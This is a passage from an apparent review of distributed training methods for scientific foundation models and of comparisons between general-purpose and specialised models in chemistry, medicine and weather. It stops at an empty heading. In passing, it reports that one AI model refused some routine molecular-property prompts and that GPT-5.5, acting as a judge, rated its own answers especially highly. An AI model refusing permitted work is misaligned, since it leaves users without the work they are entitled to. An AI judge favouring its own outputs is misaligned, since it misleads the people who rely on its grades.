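The TILES method works because the detailed weather in one place depends mostly on the nearby part of the coarse map. It cuts the map into tiles and gives each tile to a separate GPU, which compares tokens only within that tile. With N tokens in T tiles, the number of comparisons falls from N² to N²/T. If the map grows but the tiles stay the same size, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the map's size instead of its square.

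To avoid visible seams, each tile includes a halo of surrounding points, which the program discards after the calculation. Each GPU loads its halo with the input, so the GPUs don't have to exchange halos during the calculation as they would in ordinary spatial parallelism. They communicate only to average their gradients, once per batch.

Halos make very small tiles wasteful. A halo 30 points wide adds 36% to the number of points processed for a tile of 360 × 360 points, and 178% for a tile of 90 × 90. In ORBIT-2's tests on a fixed number of GPUs, training was 1.9 times as fast with 16 tiles as with no tiling, but only 1.6 times as fast with 36 tiles. Accuracy stayed about the same.

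The ORBIT-2 paper reports sequences of up to 4.2 billion tokens, but this counts the tokens the finished high-resolution map would contain. The network processes far fewer. For an output of about 1.2 billion tokens, ORBIT-2 merges 18 variables into one, works on the coarse input instead of the fine output (a factor of 60), compresses featureless areas (a factor of 4) and uses 16 tiles. This leaves 17,280 tokens per GPU.

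Wang and colleagues ran a version with 10 billion parameters on 32,768 GPUs at 1.8 exaflops, but they measured accuracy only for models with 9.5 million and 126 million parameters. When sharpening US maps from a resolution of 28 km to 7 km, the larger model had a typical error of 0.5 °C in daily minimum temperature, compared with 3.8 °C for the smaller one.

Tiles suit downscaling because distant weather hardly affects the result. A forecast for several days ahead depends on weather moving in from far away, which fully independent tiles would miss.

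### AERIS: splitting by windows

Hatanpää and colleagues wanted to train at patch size 1 on the full quarter-degree map, so activations were their main problem. Their model, AERIS, is a Swin transformer, and they split the map along its windows. Because tokens in different windows do not interact within a layer, nodes can process different windows without exchanging halos.

The windows shift from one layer to the next, so tokens have to move between nodes. Each pipeline stage already has to send its activations to the next stage, and it sends them directly to the nodes that will need them for the shifted windows. Splitting by windows therefore adds no further exchanges and makes the existing messages smaller.

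They ran the 40-billion-parameter version on a supercomputer at Argonne called Aurora, which has no connection to Microsoft's weather model. Each node has six GPUs, and each GPU has two halves that work as separate processors, which makes 12 processors per node. The processors within a node use sequence parallelism to share a set of windows. The rest of the split is:

36 window groups × 20 pipeline stages = 720 nodes for one copy of the model
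14 copies × 720 nodes = 10,080 nodes
10,080 nodes × 12 processors = 120,960 processors

The first of the 20 stages reads the input, the last writes the output, and the 18 between them hold the main layers. With windows of 60 × 60 points, each of the 36 groups would process 8 of the 288 windows.

In this version, one layer expands each token to 40,960 numbers, so its activations for the whole map take 85 GB, more than the 64 GB of memory on one processor. Divided among 36 × 12 = 432 processors, that is about 0.2 GB per processor. The window and sequence splits do not divide the parameters, so each processor still holds its stage's full set, about 2.2 billion parameters, or 18 GB with their gradients. The pipeline keeps this number manageable by dividing the model's parameters among stages.

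At full scale, the 40-billion-parameter model ran at 10.2 exaflops averaged over the whole training loop, and 11.2 exaflops excluding the time for averaging gradients and updating parameters. That is 38% of the theoretical maximum. When the team increased nodes and data in proportion (weak scaling), speed per node stayed at about 95% of its starting level. Strong scaling, which adds nodes while the amount of work stays fixed, is harder. Going from 36 to 144 window groups on the same batch used four times as many nodes but trained only about two and a half times as fast, because each processor had too little to do.

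The record run also used a very large batch. Each of its 14 copies sent 140 examples through its pipeline before an update, for a batch of 1,960, about 60 times the upper end of the range that Kieckhefen and colleagues consider safe. An 80-billion-parameter version on 8,320 nodes kept the batch to 260 but ran at only 5.3 exaflops, partly because it had fewer examples to fill its 26 pipeline stages.

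AERIS's published forecasts all came from the 1.3-billion-parameter version. At the record speed, the 40-billion-parameter model would need about 15 hours, or some 150,000 node-hours, to process the three million examples in the training schedule. But Hatanpää and colleagues estimate that training a 13-billion-parameter version at patch size 1 until it stops improving would take about 1.5 million node-hours, roughly a week on a whole exascale machine. That is ten times as much machine time for a model a third of the size, so 15 hours is probably not enough to produce a good 40-billion-parameter model.

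### BEAST: sampling the weights

BEAST, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and partners in Germany and Finland, can also split its work by random draws of its parameters. It is a Bayesian network, which stores an average and a spread for each parameter instead of a single value. For each forecast, it draws a random value for every parameter from that range, so the forecasts differ. They differ more when the training data leave parameters uncertain, as with rare weather.

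This makes training much heavier. The network has twice as many numbers to learn, and it has to process each example many times with different draws, each with its own activations. Kieckhefen and colleagues split the work along four axes:

- **Space:** four GPUs each take a quarter of the map.
- **Tensor:** two GPUs share each quarter. Each holds half of the model's parameters and half of the numbers that describe each token, so this axis divides the activations as well as the parameters. Together with the split in space, it makes a group of 8 GPUs that runs one copy of the model.
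- **Sampling:** several groups process the same example with different random draws.
- **Data:** several sets of groups process different examples.

Splitting training along the sampling axis uses more GPUs without making the batch larger, since every group of GPUs works on the same example. The extra GPUs produce more draws, which improve the uncertainty estimate.

The groups have to combine their forecasts to compute the loss, but each group needs to share only the sum of its forecasts and the sum of their squares. Suppose one group predicts temperatures of 9 and 11 °C and another predicts 10 and 14 °C. Their sums are 20 and 24, and their sums of squares are 202 and 296. The average over all four forecasts is 44 / 4 = 11 °C, and the variance is 498 / 4 − 11² = 3.5, which gives a spread of about 1.9 °C. The groups exchange two maps for each variable, however many forecasts they have made.

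Adding sampling groups still becomes less efficient at large scale. On 2,048 nodes, training produced forecasts at 52% of the ideal rate, because combining the forecasts to compute the loss takes time and all the groups read files from the same storage. When the trained model only makes forecasts, the groups do not need to combine anything and the efficiency is 82%.

A version with 2.4 billion parameters set the speed record, peaking at 3.96 exaflops on 20,480 GPUs of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich. Nobody trained that version to completion because its attention windows contain about 64,000 tokens, which makes each example take too long to process.

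For the finished model, Kieckhefen and colleagues cut the size to 700 million parameters and the windows to 1,800 tokens or fewer. It used

8 GPUs × 48 sampling groups × 4 data groups = 1,536 GPUs, or 384 nodes

Each sampling group made two draws, producing 96 forecasts of every example, and the batch size was only 4. Training ran for 983,350 updates, or about 11 passes through four decades of hourly data. At 25 hours per pass, it took between 11 and 12 days, or about 430,000 GPU-hours.

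In tests on 2022 weather, BEAST roughly matched or beat the accuracy of ECMWF's ensemble and Google DeepMind's FGN for four variables at 12 and 24 hours. The paper reports that BEAST generates large ensembles three to four times as fast as the best AI model. A 15-day forecast takes BEAST about 16 seconds on four GPUs and FGN just under a minute on a single Google TPU, so BEAST finishes sooner but is not faster per chip.

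### Why forces make training harder

Interatomic potentials have small inputs. A structure may contain only 50 atoms, far fewer than a weather map has points. But they are still hard to train at large sizes, because forces are slopes of the energy:

F = −dE/dx

A potential with one parameter, E = θx², gives a force of −2θx. With θ = 3 and x = 2, the predicted force is −12. If the correct force is −10, the loss is (−12 + 10)² = 4. Updating θ requires the derivative of the force with respect to θ, which is −2x = −4. Since the force is already a derivative of the energy, this is a second derivative of the energy, first with respect to x and then with respect to θ. The gradient of the loss is 2 × (−2) × (−4) = 16, so θ should decrease.

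In a real network, a training step has four phases. The program computes the energy, goes backwards through the network to get the forces, goes back through that backward calculation to find how the force error depends on the parameters, and then finds how the energy error depends on them. It has to keep the activations from the first backward pass as well as those from the energy calculation. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this doubles both the computing and the memory.

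UMA's two-stage training avoids most of this, because only the fine-tuning stage uses slopes. Memory is another difficulty, because potentials need 32-bit numbers for accuracy, twice the size of the 16-bit numbers in AERIS's activations.

### MatRIS-MoE and Janus

Zhou and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partner institutions, built a program called Janus to train their potential, MatRIS-MoE. The potential computes forces as slopes from the start. Its training data contain 473 million structures with about 3.6 trillion links between nearby atoms, an average of 7,610 per structure. Processing these links takes most of the computing.

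In MatRIS-MoE, each chemical element uses a fixed few of the model's many experts. In the smallest version, every element uses 4 of 72 experts, so only 190 million of the 1.09 billion parameters are active for a given atom. An atom's element does not change as it moves, so it keeps the same experts and the energy stays smooth, as it does in UMA.

Janus shards its parameters as FSDP does, gathering them before each of the four phases and discarding the gathered copies afterwards. It averages the gradients only in the last phase. It also splits the atoms of a batch among GPUs, which divides the activations. For the largest version, with 11.5 billion parameters, 64 GPUs share about 512 atoms, or about eight per GPU. Data parallelism then adds more such groups of GPUs.

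Janus splits the experts separately because the active ones change from one batch to the next. A batch of iron oxides uses different experts from a batch of drug molecules. Since the elements in a batch are known before the step starts, Janus first counts how many atoms will use each expert. It then assigns the experts in order, busiest first, each to the GPU with the least work so far, and fetches only the experts the batch needs.

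Structures also vary in size, and every GPU has to wait for the slowest GPU to finish. Suppose two GPUs have to process a batch of structures with 350, 120, 100, 90, 80 and 60 atoms. Giving the first three to one GPU and the rest to the other would split the atoms 570 to 230. Janus instead assigns structures from largest to smallest, giving each one to the GPU with the fewest atoms so far. The first GPU gets the structures of 350 and 60 atoms and the second gets the other four, so the split is 410 to 390.

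The team tested Janus on two Chinese exascale supercomputers. CNIS has about 45,000 GPU-type processors, while LineShine, in Shenzhen, has ordinary Arm-based processors and no GPUs. The 11.5-billion-parameter version reached 1.05 exaflops on CNIS and 1.20 on LineShine. When the work grew in proportion to the number of nodes (weak scaling), efficiency stayed above 90% on both machines. With a fixed amount of work, eight times as many nodes gave only about half the ideal speed-up.

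The paper puts the throughput of its larger models at 653 to 3,202 times that of UMA's training. Much of the increase comes from using up to 45,000 GPUs, or a whole CPU-based supercomputer, instead of 256 GPUs. The measure also multiplies structures per day by active parameters, so a larger model scores higher even if it processes the same number of structures per day.

These runs used batches of about 4,000 structures on CNIS and 15,000 on LineShine. In a trial with 1% of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the final energy loss by less than 10% when Zhou and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They did not report a trial with batches of 15,000.

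Only the 1.09-billion-parameter version was fully trained, because time and computing power were limited. On tests it had not been fine-tuned for, it was more accurate than the medium UMA model on strained molecules, with an average error of 0.85 kcal/mol against 0.93, and on the relative energies of forms of ice, with an error of 2.5 kJ/mol against 6.7. It was less accurate on the energies of small molecules and on reactions on one set of catalysts. The paper's claim that Janus shortens training from weeks to hours is based on speed tests of the larger models.

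### Speed records and finished models

All five systems set their speed records with larger models than the ones whose predictions were tested.

| System | Speed test | Size behind the published accuracy results |
|---|---|---|
| ORBIT (2024) | 113 billion parameters, 0.68 exaflops; 10 billion, 1.6 exaflops | 115 million |
| ORBIT-2 (2025) | 10 billion, 1.8 exaflops | 9.5 and 126 million |
| AERIS (2025) | 40 billion, 10.2 exaflops | 1.3 billion |
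| BEAST (2026) | 2.4 billion, 3.96 exaflops (peak) | 700 million |
| MatRIS-MoE (2026) | 11.5 billion, 1.2 exaflops (peak) | 1.09 billion |

A speed test needs only enough steps to measure the pace, such as the 1,000 that Zhou and colleagues ran. Training a finished model may take a million updates, and the batch size must be one at which the model still learns well. The speeds are also not directly comparable, because the weather models did most of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process much faster than the 32-bit numbers in MatRIS-MoE.

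The tests show that the largest models fit and run. Whether they would predict better depends on the amount of training data, and the Berkeley study of ERA5 found that models of around a billion parameters were already running short of it.

### Choosing a split

Many scientific models need only data parallelism. For example, the larger version of Prithvi has 600 million parameters, which take up about 10 GB in training, and each example has 1,024 tokens, so a copy of the model fits easily on one GPU. The other ways of splitting training become useful when a copy no longer fits, or when the batch is already as large as it should be.

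| Input and model | Suitable split | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Short inputs, small model | Data parallelism | Batch size |
| Short inputs or coarse maps, billions of parameters | FSDP with tensor parallelism | Traffic between nodes |
| Many layers, and a large batch does no harm | Pipeline parallelism | Idle stages |
| Fine maps, attention in windows | Spatial parallelism by window, with sequence parallelism inside each node | Too little work per GPU |
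| Fine maps, output depends only on nearby input | Independent tiles with halos | Halos that outgrow the tiles |
| Many random draws per example | Sampling parallelism | Time to combine the forecasts |
| Atoms, with forces as slopes of the energy | Parameter sharding, and splitting the atoms among GPUs | Uneven structure sizes |

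## Do general-purpose models make specialised pre-training unnecessary?

In October 2026, Ostarkov and colleagues, at the Zelinsky Institute of Organic Chemistry in Moscow, compared GPT-6 Astra with 11 chemical foundation models, including ChemBERTa and MoLFormer, which learn mainly from molecular structures. Astra beat the best chemical model on five of six tasks when given only 60 known values in a prompt. If this result holds in other fields, many groups could skip specialised pre-training.

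### The Zelinsky Institute study

Three of the tasks use laboratory measurements of how well a compound dissolves in water (ESOL), the energy change when it moves from gas into water (FreeSolv), and how it divides between water and an oily solvent (lipophilicity). Two use quantum calculations of a molecule's total energy and the energy of its lowest empty electron orbital (LUMO), taken from QM9, a public collection of 134,000 small molecules. The model has to predict a number in these five tasks, and in the sixth, BACE, whether a compound blocks an enzyme that drug developers have targeted against Alzheimer's disease.

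The team split each task's 100 molecules in 15 different ways, each time using 50 for training, 10 for choosing settings and 40 for testing. The prompt for the general-purpose models included the 60 known values and the property's name and units, but not the dataset's name. The team instructed the models to answer directly, without writing or running code.

The team tried three ways of adapting the chemical models. It froze the network and trained a separate predictor on its embeddings, fine-tuned the whole network, or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. It then kept the combination that did best on the validation molecules.

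The score for the numerical tasks is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. For BACE, the team rescaled the AUC so that chance scores 0 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| LUMO energy | 0.85 | 0.53 |
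| Energy of entering water (FreeSolv) | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility (ESOL) | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| BACE inhibition | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On LUMO energy, Astra's squared error was 15% of the error from always guessing the average, compared with 47% for the chemical model. But on BACE, ChemBERTa-2 beat Astra in all 15 repeats, with an average AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.74.

The team then tested how the comparison changes with more labels, using LUMO energy because QM9 has plenty of examples.

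| Known values | GPT-6 Astra | Best chemical model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 100 | not run | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | not run | 0.97 |

With 1,000 labels, the best chemical model (SELFormer, adapted with LoRA) scored only 0.06 higher than Astra did with 60 labels. With 10,000 labels, the chemical model ChemFM-1B reached 0.97, and several others passed 0.9. Specialised models are therefore still useful where labels are plentiful.

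### Weak points in the comparison

Ostarkov and colleagues tested an alternative to Astra that did better than the chemical models. They described each molecule with 43 properties calculated by RDKit and gave these to TabPFN or TabICL, two models pre-trained to make predictions from small tables. This scored 0.70 on LUMO energy, 0.86 on FreeSolv and 0.64 on ESOL, beating the best chemical model on all three. Astra still did better, but by less than the first table suggests. The chemical model's −4.66 on ESOL means its squared error was more than five times that of guessing the average, so the settings that looked best on the validation molecules must have failed badly on some test molecules.

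Memorisation is a bigger worry. ESOL dates from 2004, QM9 and FreeSolv from 2014 and BACE from 2016, so a general-purpose model's training data may have included the answers. To check for this, the team repeated every test with the 60 known values shuffled among the molecules. A model that relied only on those examples would then do no better than chance, so a good score must come from its training.

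Claude Opus 5.5 beat Astra on ESOL and FreeSolv, but it also predicted well from shuffled values, and the team flagged those results as suspected memorisation. All three general-purpose models did better than expected on shuffled values. Ostarkov and colleagues suggest this could happen without memorisation, because a language model may disregard implausible labels and predict from the structure, as a chemist would on seeing oily molecules labelled as highly soluble.

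The control cannot distinguish between these two explanations. It can also miss memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answers may still follow the misleading examples in its prompt. A cleaner test would use compounds first measured after the models were trained. It would also be closer to the work of chemists, who need predictions for compounds that nobody has measured.

Opus 5.5 refused some of the prompts on ESOL, lipophilicity and BACE. The team left refused answers out of the scores, so its averages rest on fewer repeats. The test sets are also small. The 15 repeats reshuffle the same 100 molecules, so each molecule lands in the test set about six times. The repeats show that the results do not depend on one lucky split, but another 100 molecules might give different scores.

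### Structures and properties

Ostarkov and colleagues conclude that knowing which molecules exist does not replace knowing their properties and the laws that connect them. They compare pre-training on structures alone to training a language model on a list of words without sentences. General-purpose models, by contrast, learn from textbooks and papers that discuss solubility, polarity and reactivity.

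The exception, BACE, fits this reading better than it first appears to. The team attributes the result to the many drug-like molecules in chemical training sets, but the winning version of ChemBERTa-2 was pre-trained on molecular properties computed with RDKit, so it had trained on more than structures.

A test of Gemini Embedding 2, a general-purpose model that turns text into lists of numbers (embeddings), gave weaker support. The team fed its embeddings of the molecules to the same predictors used for the chemical models. Some scores were close to chance, and they matched those of the chemical models only on LUMO energy. Ostarkov and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning matters as well as broad training. However, Gemini Embedding 2 differs in more than reasoning from Gemini 4 Argon, the Google model in the main test. The result does show that a general-purpose embedding is not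 yet a fast substitute for prompting a large model.

### Medical questions

Medicine has a vast published literature, which should favour general-purpose models. An early sign of this was Medprompt, a prompting method that gave a general-purpose model worked examples chosen for each question, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers over several orderings of the answer choices. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that this matched or beat medical fine-tuning on standard tests.

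In more recent comparisons, medical training improves a given model, but usually not enough to match the best general-purpose ones. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 language models on 30 medical tests and ranked them by how often each beat the others. On the tests with checkable answers, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had a win rate of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for its base model, Gemma 3. GPT-5.1 had 0.64 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.66.

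Baichuan-M3, a medical model built on the general-purpose Qwen3, ranked third of 12 on open-ended tasks, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 and well ahead of Qwen3. On questions with checkable answers, it was slightly worse than Qwen3.

The benefit also depends on what the test rewards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model built on Google's Gemma 4. On one version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders score against a checklist, medical training cut the gap to Claude Opus 5 from 27 points to 10 when the models could reason before answering. On difficult cases published in the journal *JAMA*, the model stayed about 10 points behind the leading commercial models, a gap similar to that of Gemma 4 without medical training.

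A better general-purpose model can also outperform a specialised one. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a small MedGemma model scored about 17% higher than its base model, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical training, had the highest average score. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that such rankings do not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differ in age, size and design. Isolating the effect of the extra training requires comparing a specialised model with its own base model.

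### Medical images

Specialised training has a clearer advantage on images, at least over the general-purpose models of 2025. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's MedGemma with the company's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma correctly answered 72% of multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, against 43% for Gemini, and 75% of questions about retina scans, against 28%. Gemini did better on photographs of skin, with 81% against 72%.

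Google had trained MedGemma on other examples from the same slide, retina and skin collections, which probably helped it. But it also scored higher on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays it had not been trained on, with 50 against 37.

Skin photographs look much more like the everyday pictures used to train general-purpose models than tissue slides do. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found a similar pattern with DINOv3, an image model trained without medical data. The model did well on CT scans and X-rays, sometimes matching specialised models, but much worse on pathology slides, electron microscope images and PET scans. Larger versions were not reliably better.

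### The OpenEvidence dispute

Doctors have also compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a commercial AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study published in June 2026 by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool, UpToDate Expert AI.

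In the NYU study, three AI models graded answers to 500 benchmark questions, and physicians graded answers to 100 real questions from doctors. Reviewers objected that general-purpose models may have been trained on the benchmark answers. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers access to its system for a competing product. The lead researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and the disclosures.

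In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions drawn from 620 real queries in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21.

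The queries came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company ran the survey, so the questions may suit its tool. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to +14 on HealthBench questions, which did not come from the company. Feng and colleagues also had AI models judge the same answers. The AI judges usually picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially highly. This is a reason for caution about the part of the NYU study that used AI graders.

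In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, clinicians who did not know which system was which ranked ChatGPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model, first in 96% of their assessments, ahead of OpenEvidence and another medical tool.

These studies compare finished products, which differ in how they search for sources and present answers, so none of them isolates the effect of specialised pre-training. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customisation for OpenEvidence's lead.

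### Predicting from patient records

General-purpose models do worse at predicting risk from a patient's history. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) compared RAVEN, a model trained on patient records, with the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma at predicting six conditions over two years. RAVEN had the higher AUC for all six, including 0.79 against 0.62 for dementia and 0.86 against 0.74 for heart failure, though the margin for pancreatic cancer was too uncertain to mean much. MedGemma also has medical training, but mostly as a language model, so the study compares training on text with training on patient records more than it compares general models with medical ones.

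Frontier models have the same difficulty. *TRIAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 trailed a small specialised network by 7 and 47 points on two sets of irregular patient measurements over time, using a measure that emphasises finding rare cases. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that frontier models gave realistic estimates of how long cancer patients would live, but were consistently worse at ranking patients by risk than random survival forests, an older statistical method.

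Large-scale pre-training does not always give the best results on patient records either. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) found that methods based on counting the codes in each record were competitive with both transformers and language models. The RDKit properties in the Zelinsky study were a similarly strong simple baseline.

### Weather and atoms

The case for specialised training is strongest where the training data are numbers that do not appear in published text. Writing about weather describes storms, for example, but does not give the temperature at every grid point for every hour since 1979. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) reports that no language-model agent matches GraphCast, Aurora and similar systems in numerical weather prediction.

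Output size is itself an obstacle. Ostarkov and colleagues capped Astra's answers at 24,000 tokens. Even at one token per number, the 74 million numbers in one full-resolution weather state would fill more than 3,000 such answers.

There seems to be no published direct comparison of a language model with an interatomic potential. The QM9 tasks in the Zelinsky study come closest, but Astra's R² of 0.99 on total energy is weak evidence that it could replace a potential. Most of a molecule's total energy is the sum of a fixed amount for each atom, which depends on the element. Replacing a carbon atom with an oxygen atom changes the total by about 1,000 eV, so a model can score well by counting atoms and knowing roughly what each contributes. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is still about a tenth of the spread between molecules. That is many electronvolts, far above the usual accuracy threshold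 of 1 kcal/mol (about 0.04 eV). The tasks also did not include forces.

A potential also has to be fast. In a simulation of 1,000 atoms, Meta's small UMA model computes 48,000 force values per second. A language model that reasons through each answer could not work that fast, even if its answers were accurate.

### Do general methods win in the end?

Some researchers expect general-purpose models to soon make specialised scientific models obsolete. They draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, as computing power grows, methods that can use more of it overtake methods that depend on knowledge of one field. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game.

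The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives two replies. The first is that specialised models are useful now, and scientists should not delay the discoveries they make possible until general-purpose models catch up. Its main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This reply is stronger for models that cost less to train. IFP estimates that training the weather model GenCast probably cost around $10,000, so it could pay for itself even if a better model replaced it within a year. Training Evo 2, a DNA model, used computing worth about $10 million, so more money is at risk if a better model soon replaces it.

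The second reply is that the datasets remain useful whichever kind of model works better. Developers can add them to a general-purpose model's training data or use them for fine-tuning, and users can give them to an existing model to analyse. This argument suits IFP, which wants governments to pay for more such datasets, but the Zelinsky study supports it. Astra's predictions drew on 60 known values, and someone had to measure or calculate each of them.

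The bitter lesson is also about methods, and many specialised models already use general ones. The Berkeley weather model, for example, has little meteorology built in, and a shortage of new weather data seems to have held back its largest versions. A general-purpose model that learned to forecast from the same archive would probably face the same limit.

### Combining the two

Developers can train a general-purpose model further on scientific data. *TRIAGE* trained a language model on patient measurements, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The model matched the best specialised networks after the first stage and slightly outperformed them after the second, with an average score of 57.4 against 55.5. It also writes out reasons for its predictions, which the specialised networks do not. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used LoRA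 to train a small add-on to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on hospital notes. It used earlier notes for the questions and later ones for the answers, so the labels came from the records themselves. The adapted model slightly outperformed GPT-5.

In weather forecasting, researchers have trained language models to explain numerical forecasts instead of producing them. *AFDBench* (2026) covers the written discussions that US National Weather Service forecasters publish with their forecasts. A specialised weather model supplies the numbers and the language model learns to write the discussion. Training rewards it for getting the numbers right.

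Another approach leaves both kinds of model unchanged and has the general-purpose one call specialised models as tools. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), one specialised model reads heart ultrasound reports and another reads images of heart traces. Each produces a diagnosis with a confidence level. GPT-4o weighs the two diagnoses to judge whether a patient needs admission, what caused the problem and how severe it is. The researchers tested the system on 613 cases. According to IFP, the most sophisticated AI platforms for running scientific research also use specialised models in this way.

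Tool use makes it harder to tell which model is responsible for an improvement. The survey of forecasting agents warns that if a language model helps people interpret warnings or respond faster, developers should not report this as a more accurate weather forecast. To measure what the language model adds, they should keep the numerical forecast the same.

Ostarkov and colleagues told Astra not to run code, so it could not calculate RDKit properties, fit TabPFN to the 60 known values or call a chemical model. An obvious experiment would be to give an agent access to all three and let it compare their predictions with its own. The agent might do better than any of them alone.

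## How do gaps in the training data show up as errors in use?

A scientific foundation model tends to be least reliable in situations that are rare or missing in its training data. Its average score can still be high, because those situations are usually rare in the test data too.

Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, as Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* Suppose a new weather model has twice the squared error of an old one inside cyclones and 1% less everywhere else. If the old model's error is 1 throughout, the new model's average is

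0.995 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 2 = 0.995

The new model scores better on average but much worse in the most dangerous weather. The training loss is also an average, so common cases determine most of each parameter update. A gap in the data therefore makes the model less accurate and the test less likely to reveal the errors.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for weather outside the range of the training data. For every land point and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind in 2020 that broke these records. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast.

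Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every range. The AI models forecast too few records and made hot records too cool and cold ones too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues argue that the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in a physical model still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded. They think newer AI ensembles would probably have the same problem, because those learn from the same data.

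Two studies from October 2026 dispute this. One objection is that squared-error training pulls the three AI models' forecasts towards the average, while HRES is a single simulation and can forecast an extreme.

The other objection is that the test cases were chosen by their outcome. Suppose 38, 40 and 42 °C are equally likely on many days and the record is 41 °C. The ideal average forecast is 40 °C, which has no bias over all days. But on record-breaking days the temperature is always 42 °C, so the forecast looks 2 °C too cold. A model that predicted 42 °C every day would look perfect on those days and be wrong on two days out of three. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it and got similar results on cases where both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record. However, that check still compares an average with a single simulation.

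Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, avoided both problems by comparing ensembles and scoring them on all cases. They tested forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from two Google models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN), against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They also tested that ensemble after a simple statistical correction fitted to its past errors. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 30% forecast of a record that then occurs scores 0.49.

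| Forecast | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| ECMWF ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but partly by predicting records too often, which the Brier score penalises.

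In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on thresholds increasingly far beyond the old records. They scored them with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. Two days ahead, the AI models were 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's ensemble at the heat record and 55 to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it.

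That growing lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 28 cases in the year exceeded the furthest heat threshold and ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. The AI models therefore gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. When a heat record was broken, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 3% worse than ECMWF's. For wind, three of the AI models did better than ECMWF at the record threshold, but two of them lost that lead beyond it in long-range forecasts. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

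Rankings also depend on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record heat cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two Google models lost most of their lead when scored against ERA5. They led again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where 50 to 52% of records exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's ensemble. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' repeat of the 2020 comparison of single forecasts, the temperature ranking reversed when the reference dataset changed, but HRES kept its lead in forecasting the strength of record winds.

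For heat, the evidence now favours AI ensembles. The most likely reason for the improvement is a different training objective, since these models still learned mostly from ERA5. However, neither study separates the effect of the objective from that of other differences between the models, and each covers a single year.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

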